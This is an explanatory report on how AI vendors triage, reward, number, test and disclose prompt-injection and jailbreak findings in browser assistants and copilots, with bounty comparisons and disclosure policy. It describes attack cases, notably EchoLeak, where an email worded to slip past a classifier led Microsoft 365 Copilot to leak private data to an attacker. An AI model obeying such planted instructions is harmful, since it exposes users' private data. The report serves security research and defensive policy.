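How Chrome handles conventional flaws is a useful baseline. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), software first filters out spam and duplicates, then runs the finder's demonstration of the flaw on the affected versions, adds a severity rating and assigns the report to an engineer. This first assessment, called triage, used to take a person from five minutes to more than half an hour. AI agents now propose repairs and write tests for a developer to review. Triage, repair, testing and release take one or two days, and the user then has to restart the browser.

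Evidence for an injection is harder to collect because the result depends on the model version, the earlier conversation, the page and chance. Microsoft asks finders to include the ID of the conversation in which the attack worked. Google wants people to report harmful or wrong answers through the feedback button in each product because the button also records the model version and the user's context (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). Without such a record, an engineer who tries the attack once and fails can't tell whether the report is wrong, the model has changed or the attempt was unlucky.

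Triage also determines whether the vendor treats the finding as a security flaw. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) points out that attacks on AI systems often exploit the systems' probabilistic behaviour and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. A fix can depend on the finder's persistence, as it did with HashJack, where Bugcrowd reopened the report after Cato supplied more evidence.

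An engineer who accepts the report still has to reproduce the attack. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty programme for safety problems that covers injections against its browser and agent products only if they work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI didn't specify a number of attempts in the announcement, which matters for borderline cases. If a reviewer ran each attack ten times and accepted it if it worked at least five times, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would pass only 62% of the time. One with a rate of 70% would pass 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 30% would pass 15% of the time.

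OpenAI's threshold spares it from investigating flukes, but 50% is high for attacks that criminals can send to thousands of people. The 2025 attack on ChatGPT that OpenAI used to explain its change of approach worked in 50% of tests, so it would barely qualify. In Anthropic's July 2026 browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded less than 50% of the time on average, even in the scenarios where the model was weakest. OpenAI clearly cares about rarer successes too, since its own tests track rates far below 50%, but it doesn't promise to pay outsiders for finding them.

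### What the programmes pay for

Google launched a separate bounty programme for AI products in October 2025 that excluded prompt injections and jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But the programme pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak private data, and injection is one of the main ways to do either. A researcher who finds an injection therefore seems to earn a reward only by proving that it can harm a victim. The top reward was $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as the Gemini app.

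Chrome has its own programme, which added categories for AI features in 2025, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Parker announced rewards of up to $20,000 for breaching the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. By March 2026, Chrome had received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025. SecurityWeek later reported that Google had cut its Chrome rewards, some to a tenth of their former value, after a surge in AI-driven submissions, so the $20,000 figure may be out of date.

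Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers Copilot Mode in Edge and pays awards of $250 to $30,000, with a maximum of $8,000 for manipulating a model's responses, the category that includes prompt injection. Microsoft excludes injections that affect only the attacker, attempts to extract the model's system prompt, and attacks that need extensive or unlikely actions by the user. It also excludes types of flaw that it is already looking for a broad way to fix. This last exclusion makes sense for Microsoft, which would otherwise pay for many variants of one problem, but it gives researchers less reason to look for those variants before the problem is fixed.

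Anthropic takes reports through two programmes. Its general programme covers infrastructure and code. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and harmful content but doesn't mention prompt injection. It may pay $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads only to a new warning in the documentation. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of requests, but only if the jailbreak extracts detailed information about biological threats.

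An injection against Claude in Chrome may not clearly fit either programme. ShadowPrompt fits the general programme because it was a flaw in the extension's code. A web page that gets Claude to forward an email exploits how the model responds, and it has nothing to do with biology. Anthropic has run separate contests for injections, but a researcher who finds one outside a contest can't tell from either programme's rules what it would earn.

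Perplexity publishes the least. Its *Where do I report security issues?* directs people to the company's security centre or disclosure programme but doesn't give the scope or reward amounts. The company's head of communications called the bounty programme "pretty robust", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Perplexity paid $7,000 for BragJack, so it does reward some findings.

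| Vendor | Injections | Jailbreaks | Minimum success rate | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered if they cause harm or leak data | Excluded, apart from occasional private campaigns | 50% | Not stated in the announcement |
| Google | Covered only through the harm to a victim | Excluded | None stated | $20,000 in 2025 |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Covered if they affect someone other than the attacker | Excluded if they affect only the attacker | None stated, but must work on the latest version | $8,000 for manipulating responses |
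| Anthropic | Not mentioned | Universal biological jailbreaks only | None stated | $35,000 for jailbreaks |
| Perplexity | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Vendors have practical reasons not to pay for most jailbreaks. Duplicates are hard to identify, and Google suggests that the supply of jailbreaks may be infinite, so a vendor could keep paying for new ones indefinitely. Anthropic avoids this by paying only for jailbreaks that are broad and dangerous. Its payments also suggest its priorities, since it offers up to $35,000 for a biological jailbreak but paid $600 for BragJack, which let an extension control Claude in Chrome.

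### CVE numbers and EchoLeak

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public register that gives each listed software flaw its own number. A company's security team can use the number to find which versions have the flaw, then search its computers for them. Much of this is automatic. Google, for example, checks the outside components in Chrome against several databases, including the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which builds on CVE entries. Software that relies on such databases can't warn anyone about a bypass that isn't in them.

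Many filter bypasses never get a CVE number. Vendors usually assign the numbers for their own products, so a bypass is unlikely to get one if the vendor considers it intended behaviour, as Google did with HashJack. The CVE system also works best for a distinct mistake in a particular version. A new wording that gets past a classifier may be a separate flaw or another example of a known weakness, and there may be no affected version to list. Vendors have also traditionally used CVE numbers to tell customers to install an update, which isn't necessary when the fix is on the vendor's own servers.

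In 2024, Microsoft began assigning CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. For example, it assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025.

The attacker only had to send an employee an email. Its instructions were worded as if meant for the employee, so Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine documents and followed the instructions. It put private information into its answer in a form that made the application automatically send that information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

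Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, the highest rating in its severity guide for AI systems. The guide classes an injection as critical if it can steal another user's data without any action by that user, and as important if the user has to click something. If the attacker can only change what the assistant writes, it treats this as a content problem. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers in May. Aim Security published its findings in June, and Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

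The CVE entry gave customers an official severity rating and a name for the flaw to use when questioning Microsoft, but they couldn't check the repair because they had no version number to look up. The entry's description also doesn't say whether Microsoft improved the classifier, limited what Copilot could retrieve or blocked the route the data left by. Blocking that route would probably be the longest-lasting fix, because it would work even if a differently worded email fooled both the classifier and the model.

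Microsoft offers smaller bounties for this kind of attack than for a conventional break-in. In February and March 2026, it ran a Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, open only to participants in a hacking event, that offered up to $8,000 for leaking information or manipulating the model's responses and up to $30,000 for code injection. Running code on a server can do more damage than leaking one employee's mail, but the difference is smaller when an attacker can email every employee of a company. Researchers may also be paid through other awards. Microsoft has extended its awards to findings outside its usual programmes and paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in a year, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*.

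### When the repair is a new model

Users have even less information when the vendor retrains a model or updates a classifier, because they can't tell from a new version number which attacks the product now resists. The flaw can also return with the next model or after a change to the standing instructions. Sometimes the vendor still uses the old model. In Anthropic's browser test, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came after an older model had taken over, so testing only the new model would have missed them.

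Software developers use regression tests, which rerun previously failed cases after every change, to catch flaws that return. Google's repeated attacks on Chrome's agent serve the same purpose. According to Parker, Google prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as those in advertisements and social media posts, and attacks that could do lasting harm.

Testing a model takes many runs of each test, while one run is normally enough for a rule in ordinary code. If an attack still works in 26% of attempts, ten independent attempts will all fail about 5% of the time, so ten failures in a row can't rule out a success rate of about a quarter at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures. Software can run each old attack 300 times on every new model, and a vendor can use fewer runs for attacks that would do little harm.

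As with BioShocking, testing only the original wording is too narrow, so the collection also needs unfamiliar variants and similar harmless pages. Vendors also have a reason to keep tests that have become easy, such as the two that OpenAI dropped. These tests are poor measures of progress, but a sudden fall in their scores can reveal a regression.

Outsiders can do only part of this work. Someone who finds an attack can rerun that attack on each new release, but only the vendor has everyone's reports, and most vendors don't publish which old attacks they still test. The public has to trust the vendor entirely on attacks that remain confidential.

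### The dispute over publication

Publication lets other people test whether a fix works and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Weizman, for example, publicly described the Gemini panel flaw and then found the same weakness in four other products. An attacker could have used the description to find the weakness too, but the vendors learned about a problem they might otherwise have left unfixed.

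Public attention may also speed up repairs. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports on flaws that the company Alt Security found in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had publicly identified, but not for many of the dozens it had reported privately. This is weak evidence that publicity caused the fixes, because researchers often wait for a fix before they publish. The flaws were also in conventional software, not in filters.

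The case for withholding details is stronger for filter bypasses than for most flaws. A conventional patch stops the published attack on updated copies, but after a vendor retrains a model, the attack may still work occasionally, or a slightly reworded version may work often. Users have no update to install in the meantime. An attack on one vendor's model may also work on a competitor's. When LayerX published BioShocking, it listed only one of the six products as fixed.

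From January 2027, Anthropic will normally wait 30 days before publishing a serious flaw that it finds in someone else's software and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90 days for both. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that AI models can now help write fixes and are increasingly likely to rediscover one another's findings, so a flaw may not stay secret for three months. Anthropic will also share full technical details 30 days after a patch is available, down from 45, but will agree on longer schedules for flaws that can't be fixed quickly.

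Researchers who report flaws to Anthropic get no such deadline. Under its general programme, Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them to say nothing until they have its written confirmation. Its jailbreak programme requires a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed, unless it gives permission. Secrecy is easy to defend for a technique that extracts information about biological weapons, but it would be much harder for an old attack on a browser assistant, because customers have a direct interest in knowing whether the fix still works.

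A 30-day deadline would also be hard for browser assistant vendors to meet. Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt in its extension within that time, but Microsoft took over two months to fix HashJack, and Perplexity took over three months each for HashJack and Zenity's file attack. Much of Perplexity's delay came before it started a repair, so a shorter deadline might have helped there. It would help less where a vendor has to retrain a model and check that the new version still works.

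A reasonable compromise is to publish the type of attack, its cause, the harm it did and its success rate before and after the fix, but not its exact text. The vendor can keep that text for its regression tests and share it with competitors whose products may have the same weakness. Customers would then have enough information to limit the assistant's access, and a criminal would still have to develop a working attack. If the vendor ignores the report, the researcher may need to release more detail, at least to an independent tester, to prove that the problem exists.

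### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Researchers who test AI systems in 2026 depend heavily on promises from the companies they test. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules, which forbid attacking other people's accounts, keeping any data and demanding payment for silence. But Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. It also excludes jailbreaks from the programme that contains this promise. People can report jailbreaks by email, but Anthropic doesn't state whether the promise covers the testing needed to find them.

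A vendor's promise not to sue researchers binds only that vendor, and tests of browser assistants usually involve other companies' websites. Brave's demonstration against Perplexity's Comet, for example, used Reddit and Gmail, and a promise from Perplexity would not have bound either site's owner. OpenAI requires researchers who test connections through the Model Context Protocol to follow the other companies' terms of service.

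In 2022, the US Justice Department adopted a policy that tells prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The department can withdraw the policy because it isn't a law, and companies can still sue researchers. The policy was also written for security flaws, so it applies more clearly to research on an injection that steals email than to research on a jailbreak that produces harmful text.

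US copyright law also restricts breaking digital locks, with an exemption for security research. In 2024, the Copyright Office considered a further exemption for researchers who test AI systems for problems such as bias and harmful output, and recommended against it. The next regular review is due in 2027. Until the law is clearer, researchers can lower their legal risk by using only their own accounts and invented data, as Zenity did when it planted a file of dummy credentials for Comet to steal.
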